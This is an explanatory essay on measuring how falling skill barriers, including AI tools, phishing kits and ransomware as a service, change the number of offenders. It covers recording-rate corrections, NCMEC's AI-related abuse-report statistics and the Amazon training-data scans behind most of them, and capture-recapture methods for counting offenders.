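# Measuring how falling skill barriers change the number and profile of offenders

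## What a skill barrier does and what can change when it falls

A skill barrier is the knowledge and practice a person needs to commit a given offence with a reasonable chance of success. The barrier is high for forging a banknote and almost absent for shoplifting. Barriers can fall when tools, paid services or instructions spread an ability from a few skilled people to many, a change called capability democratization. This is easiest to see online, where copying a tool costs almost nothing.

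The skill barrier to computer crime has fallen several times. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a tiny population of fairly skilled people in the 1980s and early 1990s who built their own tools and broke into networks with them. Apprentices followed, running other people's tools without much idea of how they worked. A trade in tools developed, and later a trade in helping customers who couldn't get the tools to run. Eventually the sellers found it more profitable to do the technical part themselves and rent out the result.

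Four offences show how falling skill barriers affect the number of offenders. One is making sexual images of a real person without their consent, usually from ordinary photographs. This once took patience and some skill with photo-editing software, but apps and image generators can now do it. Phishing uses counterfeit messages and login pages to collect people's passwords. A phishing kit bundles the counterfeit page with code that forwards whatever victims type, so the buyer doesn't have to program anything. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In ransomware as a service, developers supply the software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks for a share of the proceeds. Swatting is making a false emergency report so that armed police go to somebody's home. The caller has to find the address, hide their own identity and sound believable, and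 technology can help with each of these tasks.

All four raise the same problem. If the count of such an offence rises after a tool spreads, people who had never offended may have started, or existing offenders may have begun to offend more often. Or perhaps neither happened, and victims, platforms and police noticed and recorded more of what was already going on. The count alone can't show which of these happened, and the answer matters a good deal for deciding how to respond.

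### Offenders, offences and records

A simple identity keeps the possibilities apart:

**Recorded offences = N × f × r**

N is the number of people who commit the offence at least once in a period. The offending frequency, f, is the average number of offences per active offender in that period. The recording rate, r, is the share of offences that end up in a given dataset, through reporting, detection and classification. Multiplying N by f gives the incidence, the true number of offences whether or not anyone records them. A second identity swaps recording for damage:

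**Total harm = N × f × average harm per offence**

Both hold by definition, so no evidence could refute them. They are useful because they show how little we can infer from a raw count, which is one known number that depends on three unknowns. If recorded offences quadruple, N may have quadrupled, N and r may each have doubled, or the same offenders may be offending four times as often. The value of r also depends on the dataset as well as the offence. A platform's abuse reports and a police force's crime figures will have different values of r for the same conduct, and the two can move in opposite directions.

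The split between N and f comes from research on criminal careers. Alfred Blumstein and colleagues set it out in a 1986 report for the US National Research Council. They wrote the crime rate as C = λd, where d is the share of the population that is criminally active (participation) and λ is the number of crimes per active offender per year (frequency). In their example, a population of 100,000 suffers 1,000 crimes, which could be committed by ten people responsible for a hundred each or a hundred people responsible for ten each. Locking up a handful of people could work in the first case but would be impractical in the second, where preventing people from starting looks like the better option.

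They also had a forerunner of r, which was q, the probability that a crime leads to an arrest. An offender who commits λ crimes a year averages λq arrests, so someone who commits eight crimes a year with a 10 percent chance of arrest for each averages 0.8 arrests. Police records are therefore a sample of crime, distorted by victims' choices about what to report and officers' choices about whom to arrest. The r used here is broader than q because a dataset can record an offence even when nobody identifies the offender.

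Separating participation from frequency has proved useful in studying ordinary crime. In 1980, American men were arrested for robbery at 13.6 times the rate of women. Among active offenders, however, the National Research Council panel's preliminary figures put men's frequency of offending at less than twice women's, even for robbery. Unless the police were much more likely to catch the men, most of the gap came from more men than women committing robbery at all. A researcher who tried to explain the gap by how often offenders commit robbery would have missed most of it. Anyone who sees more phishing and concludes that there must be more phishers could make a similar mistake, because the same phishers may be sending more messages.

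N depends on what counts as an offence and on the length of the period, because a longer period includes more of the people who offend only rarely. This makes N harder to interpret for tools that people try out of curiosity. If a hundred thousand people each use an app once, they add as much to N as a hundred thousand committed offenders would, even though their f is only one. Because f is an average, it hides large differences between offenders. The panel found that the median offender committed a handful of crimes a year, while a small percentage committed more than a hundred.

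N for one offence can also grow without anybody new turning to crime, because existing offenders can switch to it. Most active offenders in the panel's evidence committed a variety of crimes. Displacement is a move of offenders from one offence, tool or site to another without a change in the total. If 10,000 people give up credit card fraud for phishing because a kit has made phishing easier, the phishing figures will show 10,000 new offenders, but the total number of fraudsters will not change.

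### A threshold model

How much should N grow when a barrier falls? Assume that a motivated person offends if two conditions hold: their skill exceeds the barrier, b, and the expected gain exceeds the cost, where cost includes time, money and the risk of punishment. In the simplest version every motivated person finds the gain worth the cost, and only skill holds anyone back. Then

**N(b) = motivated people × share of them with skill above b**

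In this invented example, the skill of one million motivated people follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the barrier is measured in standard deviations above average skill.

| Barrier b | Share with enough skill | Offenders, N | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.135% | 1,350 | |
| 2 | 2.28% | 22,750 | 17 times |
| 1 | 15.9% | 158,700 | 7 times |
| 0 | 50% | 500,000 | 3 times |

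Each row lowers the barrier by the same amount, but the effects differ widely. Lowering it from 3 to 2 multiplies the number of offenders by 17, because very few people are above 3 and many more are just below. Lowering it from 1 to 0 only triples the number. Likewise, a drop of a tenth of a standard deviation adds about 38 percent to N when the barrier is at 3 and about 8 percent when it is at 0. In absolute terms, though, the step from 1 to 0 has the larger effect. It adds more than 340,000 entrants, meaning people who offend only because the barrier has fallen, while the step from 3 to 2 adds 21,400. The largest percentage rises should therefore appear in offences that were rare and difficult, and the largest numbers of new offenders in offences that were already fairly easy.

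The figure of 17 is somewhat suspect because it depends on the far tail of the skill distribution, which nobody knows much about. A logistic distribution with the same mean and spread looks almost identical to the bell curve on a graph but has slightly fatter tails. With that distribution, the same step raises N from about 4,300 to 25,900, a factor of six. The general pattern of large multiples for high barriers and smaller ones for low barriers holds under both distributions, but a forecast of the multiple for a particular offence would change with the choice of distribution.

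Harm also doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of offenders. Suppose the original 1,350 offenders are practised and each commit 10 offences a year, causing 10 units of harm per offence, while the 21,400 entrants each commit 2 a year, causing 1 unit per offence.

| | Offenders | Offences | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier at 3 | 1,350 | 13,500 | 135,000 |
| Barrier at 2 | 22,750 | 56,300 | 177,800 |
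| Barrier at 2, and the old offenders work twice as fast | 22,750 | 69,800 | 312,800 |
| Barrier at 2, and entrants do as much harm per offence as the old offenders | 22,750 | 56,300 | 563,000 |

The second row has 17 times as many offenders, about 4 times as many offences and only 1.3 times as much harm. Average frequency (f) drops from 10 to about 2.5 because the newcomers offend less often, not because any of the original offenders has slowed down. Someone who tracked only f might wrongly conclude that offenders were losing interest.

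Police records could be even more misleading. If police record 5 percent of offences by practised offenders and 20 percent of those by the clumsier entrants, recorded offences rise nearly 14-fold, from 675 to about 9,200, while harm rises by a third.

Discussions of novices tend to skip the effect in the third row. A tool that makes a crime possible for beginners will often save time for experts too. In this example, one experienced offender does as much harm as fifty entrants, and doubling the output of all 1,350 experienced people adds 135,000 units of harm, three times what all 21,400 entrants do.

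Whether the second row or the fourth is closer to the truth depends on where the harm comes from. If it comes from the offender's judgement, such as choosing a company that can pay a large ransom and negotiating well, novices with good software will still do less damage than experts. If the tool itself produces most of the harm, novices can do as much damage as experts. A convincing sexual image hurts the person in it whether it took a week to make or ten seconds. Swatting is partly like this, because the danger comes largely from the armed response, and police who believe the call will respond the same way however inexperienced the caller is.

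### What else holds offenders back

The model treats skill and motive as unrelated, but in practice they are probably connected, and the link could run either way. Someone who badly wants to break into computer networks tends to learn how, so the people still below the barrier may be mostly those who never wanted to very much. If only one in ten of the 21,400 newly capable people finds the crime worth the trouble, N rises to about 3,500, which is 2.6 times its old level rather than 17 times. On the other hand, a good programmer can earn a decent living legally, and Hughes and colleagues point out that competition from the legitimate technology industry draws talent away from crime. The people with the strongest motives may then be those who lack the skill, and a lower barrier would lead to more offending than the simple model predicts. The first pattern seems more likely for hacking as a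 craft and the second for fraud, though this is a guess.

The barrier may also have been lower than it looked. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A "sophisticated attack"?* that almost every cybercrime gets reported as a sophisticated attack, which they attribute to incentives to present ordinary events that way. According to Hughes and colleagues, offenders in most cybercrime already rely on scripts, templates and exploits that other people made and shared. In the model's terms, b was perhaps nearer 1 than 3 before any recent tool arrived, in which case another drop would multiply the number of offenders only modestly.

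Then there are all the things an offender needs besides skill. The most useful map of these comes from Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, who treat cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship and ask of each new crime what a business analyst would ask of a start-up. Their account of how a criminal use of technology spreads has six stages:

1. Preconditions create the opportunity. Nobody could run a ransomware business before victims kept valuable data on connected machines and had some way to pay a stranger.
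2. Would-be offenders have to get over barriers to entry, such as skill or access to particular resources.
3. Some of them find a way to scale the crime up beyond the first experiments.
4. Bottlenecks slow the scaling down.
5. Defenders turn out to be absent, or ineffective.
6. Saturation sets a limit to growth, for instance because offenders compete for the same victims.

In this framework, skill is one example of one of the six stages. A tool that removes the need for skill will change the total only if the other five stages allow it. This is a strong reason to doubt any forecast that many more people will commit a crime just because anyone now can. The framework also has a weakness, which is that an analyst with six stages to choose from can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Anderson and colleagues built it from case studies and hope only that it may help predict which new crimes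 will succeed.

For crimes that aim at money, cashing out is the obvious bottleneck. Stealing a bank password and turning it into spendable money are separate jobs, and the second often requires money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. In the earlier invented example, suppose the available mules can handle 20,000 thefts a year. Before the barrier falls, they handle all 13,500 thefts. Afterwards, offenders attempt 56,300 thefts but collect on only 20,000. Attempts have roughly quadrupled while successful thefts have risen by about half, so a dataset that records attempts would show a much larger increase in crime than one that records successful thefts.

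Finance is another barrier. A criminal group can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to fund new products from its own income. The summary of *Silicon den* on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers, likens such a group's position to "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Trustworthy partners are also hard to find. Lusthaus (2025) finds it puzzling that cybercrime became an industry despite intense distrust among participants, who can't realistically take each other to court. An entrant with an excellent tool but no reputation still has to find suppliers who won't cheat them.

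*Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes how the services that let unskilled customers commit cybercrime depend on tedious, poorly paid maintenance, such as keeping servers running and answering complaints (Light Blue Touchpaper summary, 2020). It contrasts this with the usual picture of an underground full of exciting, technically skilled deviance. Boredom affects both N and f. People drawn in by the glamour may leave when they discover what the job involves, and those who stay can do only so much administration in a week. A tool that writes code doesn't ease this constraint, but one that answers customers' messages might, even though it teaches nobody anything about hacking.

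Most people also learn to offend from other people. Hughes and colleagues think new members of hacking forums value the company and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge, which may be part of why novices there have so far got little out of AI coding tools. Instructions can replace the knowledge, but they don't supply friends who think the crime is normal.

Saturation is last on the list and the easiest to add to the model, because it makes the expected gain depend on how many others commit the same fraud. Suppose the victims of some fraud can lose $50 million a year in total, however many fraudsters target them, and a fraudster needs to make $5,000 to think it worthwhile. Then there is room for 10,000 fraudsters. Lowering the barrier from 3 to 2 makes 22,750 people capable, but entry stops at 10,000, each fraudster takes far less than the original 1,350 did, and the victims' total losses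 don't change. In real markets, though, offenders can use new tools to reach victims whom nobody reached before, for instance in languages the offenders don't speak, which increases the total that victims can lose.

Nearly all of this literature concerns crime for profit, but only two of the four offences are clearly committed for profit. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate needs no money mule, business partner or customers, and making the image doesn't use up the opportunity for others, as a fraudster's theft can. The same is true of a swatting call made out of spite. Because fewer other bottlenecks keep N from growing when the skill barrier to these offences falls, the simple threshold model may fit them better than it fits the cybercrime for which researchers have the most data. The remaining limits are mostly lack of motive and fear of getting caught.

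### How far cybercrime had become a commodity

If outsiders can buy their way past the skill barrier, there should be a market where they do it. *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) looked for that market in data from eight anonymous online marketplaces between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. The data covered about 44,000 listings outside the drug trade and more than 564,000 transactions.

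They looked there because of transaction cost economics, the study of when businesses make something themselves and when they buy it. A commodity is much the same from any seller, so the buyer can deal once with a stranger and walk away. Anonymous markets allow that kind of sale and use ratings and escrow to limit cheating. Custom work needs a relationship between buyer and seller, so it will be sold elsewhere. If the parts of a cybercrime had become commodities, these markets were therefore a sensible place to find them, and an aspiring criminal could replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy".

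The team first broke common criminal business models into their parts. Ransomware, for example, needs somebody to develop the malware, distribute it, deal with the victims and cash out. They then trained a classifier to sort listings into those parts, and it was right a little over three-quarters of the time. They used buyers' feedback as a stand-in for sales, which gives a minimum because not every buyer leaves feedback.

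Most parts of the chain were for sale, but van Wegberg and colleagues found no offers for three of them, including customer support for victims. Sales between criminal businesses came to only about $8 million over the whole period, and cash-out goods made up about 93 percent of that. Malware earned its sellers $57,598 and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) $17,603. Price can't have kept buyers away, since the median malware listing cost $5.45. Guides and tutorials, by contrast, brought in $2.6 million, more than four times as much as all the technical components combined. People were paying to learn, whether or not the guides taught them anything, and the researchers distinguish buying a guide from outsourcing part of the crime.

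The cash-out figure does not prove that laundering money was the scarce skill, because the category consisted largely of credit card details. Many of these were stolen, and some were computer-generated numbers that would pass a simple check. Such details are closer to raw material than to a laundering service.

The paper's better argument starts from ransomware's takings, which the FBI put at over $1 billion in 2016. The components for a ransomware operation seemed to be available on these markets for small sums. Profits that large should have attracted newcomers to buy and assemble the components, and their purchases should have produced a surge in trade. Trade grew but did not surge. Van Wegberg and colleagues conclude that commoditization was "spottier" than people had assumed and that bottlenecks remained in parts of the chain that nobody could simply buy. TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don’t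 simply buy their technology off the shelf* reports that Van Wegberg's doctoral research reached the same conclusion in 2020, finding that aspiring cybercriminals still faced many entry barriers.

The study's data stop in May 2017, and the researchers acknowledge that anonymous markets are poorly suited to subscriptions and affiliate programmes. Ransomware as a service works through affiliate programmes. A newcomer gets the software from its developer and pays with a share of the ransom, instead of buying malware from a stranger for $5, so the arrangement would not appear in the market listings. The study is therefore good evidence that few people were assembling cybercrimes from parts bought on open markets, but much weaker evidence that few were getting past the skill barrier by other routes.

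One of its observations fits the worked example fairly well. The services that had most fully become commodities, and so had removed the skill barrier, were booters, which knock a website or a person's internet connection offline for a fee. Their customers seemed to be mostly private individuals attacking other private individuals, often over personal grudges.

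## Separating more offending from more reporting

Of the three unknowns behind a recorded count, the recording rate r can most easily change without any additional offences. A new form, law or scanner can change it, and these often appear around the same time as the tool whose effect a researcher wants to measure.

### How an offence becomes a number

An offence has to get through five steps before it appears in a statistic:

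1. Somebody notices it. A victim spots an odd payment on a bank statement, or a platform's software flags a file. Better scanners raise the share of offences that anyone notices. A person whose photograph a stranger has turned into a sexual image may never find out.
2. Somebody recognises it as a crime. Legislators can criminalise conduct that used to be legal, and news coverage can persuade victims that something is worth a complaint, which may explain part of the 2024 surge in South Korean reports of sexual deepfakes.
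3. Somebody reports it. An online form makes this easier and a legal duty makes it compulsory, while embarrassment works the other way.
4. Somebody classifies it. If there is no category for an offence, as is often the case with swatting, officials file it under something else. When they add a category, the count starts near zero and climbs as people learn to use it.
5. Somebody counts it. A fraudster who empties five accounts can count as one offence or five, depending on the rules.

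The recording rate is the product of the shares of offences that pass each step, so modest changes compound. With five steps, if the share passing each one rises by a quarter, say from 40 to 50 percent, recorded offences roughly triple while offending stays the same.

A single change in reporting law can sharply increase the number of reports. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, the national channel for reporting child sexual exploitation. Online platforms already had to report images of abuse to it. In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Reports of trafficking then rose more than tenfold in a year, and NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) attributes the increase to the new law.

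Counting rules also greatly affect CyberTipline figures, because people share the same files repeatedly. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies submitted 26.3 million videos that year, of which only 28 percent were unique.

### The AI-related reports at NCMEC

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number of CyberTipline reports connected with generative AI as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. At face value that is a 14-fold rise followed by a 22-fold rise, which is roughly what the threshold model predicts when a tool removes a high barrier. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from one account, Amazon AI Services, and had nothing to do with people making images with AI. The full breakdown for 2025 looks like this (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material):

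| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without text prompts | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ |
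| A link to AI, but too little detail to tell what it was | 133,000+ |

The 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made material are less than half a percent of the total. NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports about offenders by adding the attempts and the altered files, but four-fifths of those are for "engaging with or altering a file", a category vague enough to cover both making a new image and uploading an old one to a chatbot.

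The confusion began with a checkbox on the reporting form that has let companies mark a file as "Generative AI" since October 2023. NCMEC's documentation defines this as a file believed to contain AI-generated content. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, interviewed companies and NCMEC staff and found that companies ticked the box for various reasons. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that a tick could mean a newly generated image, a text prompt asking for one, an old image that a user had uploaded, or an old image in training data.

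In July 2025 the New York Times gave a figure of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. The next day it ran a correction, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, saying that the number included attempts to create material as well as finished material. The corrected description was still wrong about Amazon's reports. In a September post, NCMEC called the increases alarming and also gave no breakdown.

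The correction came in two stages. In January 2026 a Bloomberg investigation, reproduced in The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, quoted an Amazon spokesperson as saying that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been checking web data against a database of known abuse images before training its models. Commentators then concluded, mostly wrongly, that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of old images of real victims. Amazon had deliberately set its software to accept loose matches. In April, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that its staff had reviewed the 1,098,047 reports from training data and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM, and that the company had retracted the other 99.6 percent.

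So the identity needs an extra term for this dataset:

**Recorded offences = N × f × r + false entries**

Most of the 1.5 million belongs in the last term. The 4,376 confirmed files are real abuse material, but they don't help estimate how many people were using AI to offend.

One company could distort the series this much because a few companies file most of the reports. About 300 companies reported to the CyberTipline in 2025, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of its 21.3 million reports on all subjects. Members of the public sent about 170,000.

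Some of the reaction to the Bloomberg story played down AI-related reports too much. Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-made material were very low in volume and had never increased massively, relying partly on an NCMEC official's remark that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with the breakdown NCMEC has since published. Without Amazon's 1.1 million, roughly 400,000 AI-related reports remain for 2025, six times the total for 2024. The rise could be larger still if Amazon is excluded from both years. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if it marked those as AI-related too, the other companies' total rose 11-fold, from about 36,000 to 400,000.

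Reports from other companies therefore increased a lot, but it's much less clear that offending increased as much. OpenAI sent 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). The company pointed to greater capacity for reviewing content, new image upload features, and user growth. More reviewers raise r, while more users could mean more offenders. Image uploads could raise both r and the number of offenders, because they give the company more material to scan and offenders a new way to misuse the product.

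The checkbox also missed most AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in reports as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000. Anyone relying on the companies' labels would also have counted around a million reports that had nothing to do with AI-made images.

### Figures from 2026

The broad label is still in use. Childlight, a child-safety institute at the University of Edinburgh, leads the page for its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) with an 8,411 percent rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) traces the number to the American series, which rose from 4,700 reports in 2023 to just over 400,000 in 2025. That total apparently excludes Amazon's reports,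 but it still includes every other use of AI. Childlight cautions that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

EconoTimes also says NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports, while NCMEC's page gives the number as 133,000. The higher figure seems more likely to be complete, because the published categories outside Amazon add up to only about 330,000 without it.

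A separate count comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed. IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the counts as 6,310 and 4,512. Because the first count covers only six months, the monthly rate nearly tripled, a much bigger rise than the 40 percent in the headline. The charity itself identified these images as AI-generated, so an ambiguous checkbox can't inflate the total. But the total depends on how much the analysts search and where, and one person can generate thousands of images.

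NCMEC's figures for 2026 will be hard to compare with earlier ones. After a Senate inquiry into eight companies that April, NCMEC reported that all eight had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). In a June letter, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC to separate the AI-linked reports into enticement, abuse material and trafficking, and to provide some figures up to the first quarter of 2026. That breakdown would help, but it would still not separate generating an image from uploading one.

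### Setting victim surveys beside police records

A victim survey asks a random sample of people what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police, so comparing its estimate with the police count gives an estimate of r. For this to work, both sources must cover the same offences, people and period, and victims must know about the offence, remember when it happened and be willing to tell an interviewer.

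The two sources diverged in England and Wales. In the year to March 2013, the police and Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, recorded about 229,000 frauds, 27 percent more than the year before. But in the national crime survey, the share of card owners who had suffered card fraud barely changed, from 4.7 percent to 4.6 percent. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which published both figures, said the recorded rise should be seen in the context of individual police forces handing the recording of fraud over to Action Fraud.

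r probably rose, although card fraud is only one kind of fraud, and the survey didn't ask about most other kinds until October 2015, when it added questions on fraud and computer misuse in general. The first full-year estimates, for the year to September 2016, were 3.6 million frauds and 2 million computer misuse offences, on top of 6.2 million other crimes. Including these offences nearly doubled the survey's headline total, so changes in recording can distort survey trends too.

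Later rounds of the survey found that fewer than one in seven frauds reached the police or Action Fraud. If one fraud in seven is recorded, full reporting would multiply the count by seven, and any larger increase would have to come from more fraud, false entries or a change in what counts as fraud.

Surveys are less useful for the other offences here. A household survey misses ransomware attacks on companies, and a survey of adults misses a schoolgirl whose classmate has made a sexual image of her. Even a survey that covers the right people will find few victims of rare offences. If swatting affects one adult in 10,000 each year, a survey of 30,000 adults will find about three victims, too few to measure a trend.

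### Dividing by the recording rate

Dividing the recorded count by an estimate of the recording rate, r, gives an estimate of the total number of offences. This correction is least reliable when r is low, which is also when it is most needed, because the same error in r then changes the result more. Suppose police record 10,000 offences and r is thought to be 10 percent, which implies 100,000 offences. If r is really 5 percent, there were 200,000, and if it is 15 percent, there were about 67,000. At a recording rate of 50 percent, an error of five points in either direction would change the result by only about a tenth.

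Trends are less sensitive to errors in r, the share of offences that are recorded. If r is wrong by the same factor in both years, the error cancels, so a researcher can estimate how fast an offence is growing without knowing r, as long as r hasn't changed. If r has changed, the bias can be large. For example, if recorded offences rise from 10,000 to 30,000 while r rises from 10 to 20 percent, incidence has grown by half, from 100,000 to 150,000, but a researcher who assumed a constant r would report that it had tripled.

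A lower skill barrier can itself change r, even if victims and police behave exactly as before. In the earlier invented example, police recorded a larger share of the clumsier entrants' offences. After the barrier fell, 9,200 offences were on record. Dividing that number by the old rate of 5 percent gives roughly 185,000 offences, more than three times the true figure of 56,300. If newcomers are easier to catch, a survey from before the tool arrived can't be relied on for the rate afterwards.

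### Using bounds when the rate is unknown

Often nobody has a credible estimate of r, but a range may be defensible. Suppose again that recorded offences rise from 10,000 to 30,000, and that r is known only to lie between 5 and 20 percent in each year. Incidence was between 50,000 and 200,000 before the rise and between 150,000 and 600,000 after it. It could therefore have changed by anything from a fall of a quarter to a 12-fold rise.

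These bounds are wide, but an assumption about how much r changed would narrow them. If r did not fall and at most doubled, incidence rose between 1.5-fold and threefold, whatever r was to begin with. The next question is whether r could have more than doubled, and the dates of new laws, forms and scanners are relevant evidence.

The same method works for ambiguous categories. NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. Another 133,000 reports are unclear, so the total is between about 182,000 (if none of them belong in this category) and 315,000 (if all of them do). EconoTimes gives a higher figure for unclear reports, which raises the upper bound to more than 380,000. These bounds assume that companies described their other reports correctly, which would have been badly wrong for Amazon's reports. They also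 exclude offences that nobody reported.

### Sources that don't depend on victims

Another approach is to use data that don't depend on victims' reports, such as denial-of-service attacks recorded by network sensors. Using these data to measure a trend assumes that the sensors' coverage stays the same and that attackers don't switch to methods the sensors can't detect. Automatic detection also doesn't guarantee a stable count. Amazon's scanner, a similar kind of sensor, produced over a million false entries because its matching threshold was too loose.

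Insurance claims partly solve the reporting problem for crimes against businesses. Victims still have to file claims, but they have a financial reason to do so, and insurers know how many policies they have sold. Claims per thousand policies are therefore easier to interpret than a raw count of attacks. The method assumes that insured companies resemble uninsured ones and that policy terms stay the same. If insurers raise deductibles from $10,000 to $50,000, many smaller attacks will disappear from the data even if offending hasn't changed.

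### Comparing offences that share a reporting channel

A change in reporting often affects several offences at once. If a new tool makes one offence easier but not another, and both are reported through the same channel, the second can show how much of the recorded increase in the first comes from reporting. Suppose recorded cases of the first offence rise sixfold and those of the second double. Dividing six by two suggests that the first offence became three times as common, assuming that the true level of the second stayed constant and that the reporting rate rose by the same factor for both.

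NCMEC's figures for the first halves of 2024 and 2025 show how hard it can be to find a suitable comparison.

| Category | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sextortion | 13,842 | 23,593 | 1.7 times |
| Online enticement | 292,951 | 518,720 | 1.8 times |
| Sadistic online enticement | 508 | 1,093 | 2.2 times |
| Child sex trafficking | 5,976 | 62,891 | 10.5 times |
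| Generative AI | 6,835 | 440,419 | 64 times |

Excluding Amazon's 380,000 reports leaves about 60,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, or 105,000 using the New York Times' higher total, a 9-fold to 15-fold increase. Adjusting for the growth in reports of financial sextortion, in which offenders blackmail victims for money with sexual images, implies that AI-related exploitation grew five- to ninefold. The implied change ranges from a slight fall to a rise of about half if the adjustment uses trafficking reports instead.

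Neither trafficking nor sextortion reports are a sound comparison for reports of AI-made abuse images. The REPORT Act created a new duty to report trafficking, whereas companies already had to report AI-made abuse images, so using trafficking reports to adjust for increased reporting probably overcorrects. The new law also covers sextortion, and AI affects that offence too, since NCMEC finds that blackmailers increasingly use it to make the images. Reports of abuse images made without AI, from the same companies in the same months, would be a closer match because the same reviewers are likely to handle both kinds.

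## Estimating how many offenders there are

Correcting for the recording rate gives the number of offences, but these could be the work of a few frequent offenders or many occasional ones. Police can't count offenders directly because they never identify most of them. Criminologists have borrowed a method called capture-recapture from ecologists, who have the same difficulty counting fish in a lake.

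### Two lists

The simplest version needs two lists of people from the same hidden population. In a study of people who inject drugs, *Estimating the Size of Key Populations in Kampala, Uganda*, distributors gave bracelets to 467 people in a first round and 450 in a second, and 54 people were in both. So 12 percent of the second group had also been in the first. If the second group was a fair sample, the first round had reached 12 percent of everybody, and 467 is 12 percent of about 3,892. As a formula:

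**N = (people on list A × people on list B) ÷ people on both lists**

For a crime, the lists might be a year's arrests and the customer records of a service that police have seized. The formula works if being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other, everyone has a similar chance of getting caught, and the researcher can recognise the same person on both lists. If police used the customer records to decide whom to arrest, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. If someone appears under a different name on each list, the researcher may count them as two people, which makes the estimate too high.

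The second problem is serious online. Macdonald (2016) used related methods to estimate the number of buyers, vendors and money launderers on three websites that facilitate financial fraud. Few people turned up on more than one site, and Macdonald concluded that the sites were parts of a collective market much larger than anyone could observe. The small overlap could also mean that people were loyal to one site or changed their names between sites.

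With a third list, researchers can estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other, instead of assuming that they don't. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) combined Dutch police reports, the cases of a company that helps victims recover, and the websites where attackers publish stolen data. It counted attacks, so its result is an estimate of incidence. Estimating N in the same way would require knowing who carried out each attack.

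### One list of repeat arrests

Often there is only one list, but it can be enough if some people appear on it more than once. Let n be the number of people caught at least once, f1 the number caught exactly once and f2 the number caught exactly twice. These counts f1 and f2 are unrelated to f, the offending frequency. If almost nobody is caught twice, the population of offenders is probably large.

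To turn this into a number, suppose that arrests are independent events and that each offender averages *a* arrests in the period. The number of arrests per offender then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the shares of offenders with zero, one and two arrests are e^(−a), a·e^(−a) and a²·e^(−a)/2. Squaring the second share and dividing by twice the third gives e^(−a), which is the first. The same calculation with the observed counts, f1²/(2·f2), therefore estimates how many offenders the police never caught. Adding the people they did catch gives a formula that the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1987:

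**N ≥ n + f1² / (2·f2)**

The estimate f1²/(2·f2) is a lower bound because some offenders are easier to catch than others. Those who are easy to catch supply most of the repeat arrests, which makes the police look more thorough than they are. *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (Böhning and van der Heijden, 2009) shows that when *a* varies between offenders, the true number of uncaught offenders can be above this estimate but not below it, provided each person's arrests still follow a Poisson distribution.

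Suppose police catch 100 people once and 10 people twice. Then n is 110, the number never caught is at least 100²/20 = 500, and there are at least 610 offenders in total. This bound is far more sensitive to each person caught twice than to each person caught once. If only five people had been caught twice, it would have been 1,105.

Daniel Zelterman's estimator, from 1988, uses the same two counts differently. It estimates the average number of arrests as a = 2·f2/f1, and then divides the number of people caught by the chance of being caught at least once:

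**N = n / (1 − e^(−a))**

In the example, *a* is 0.2, the chance of being caught is about 18 percent, and N is about 607. Böhning and van der Heijden's formula for the uncertainty in *a* gives a 95 percent interval for N of about 350 to 1,110.

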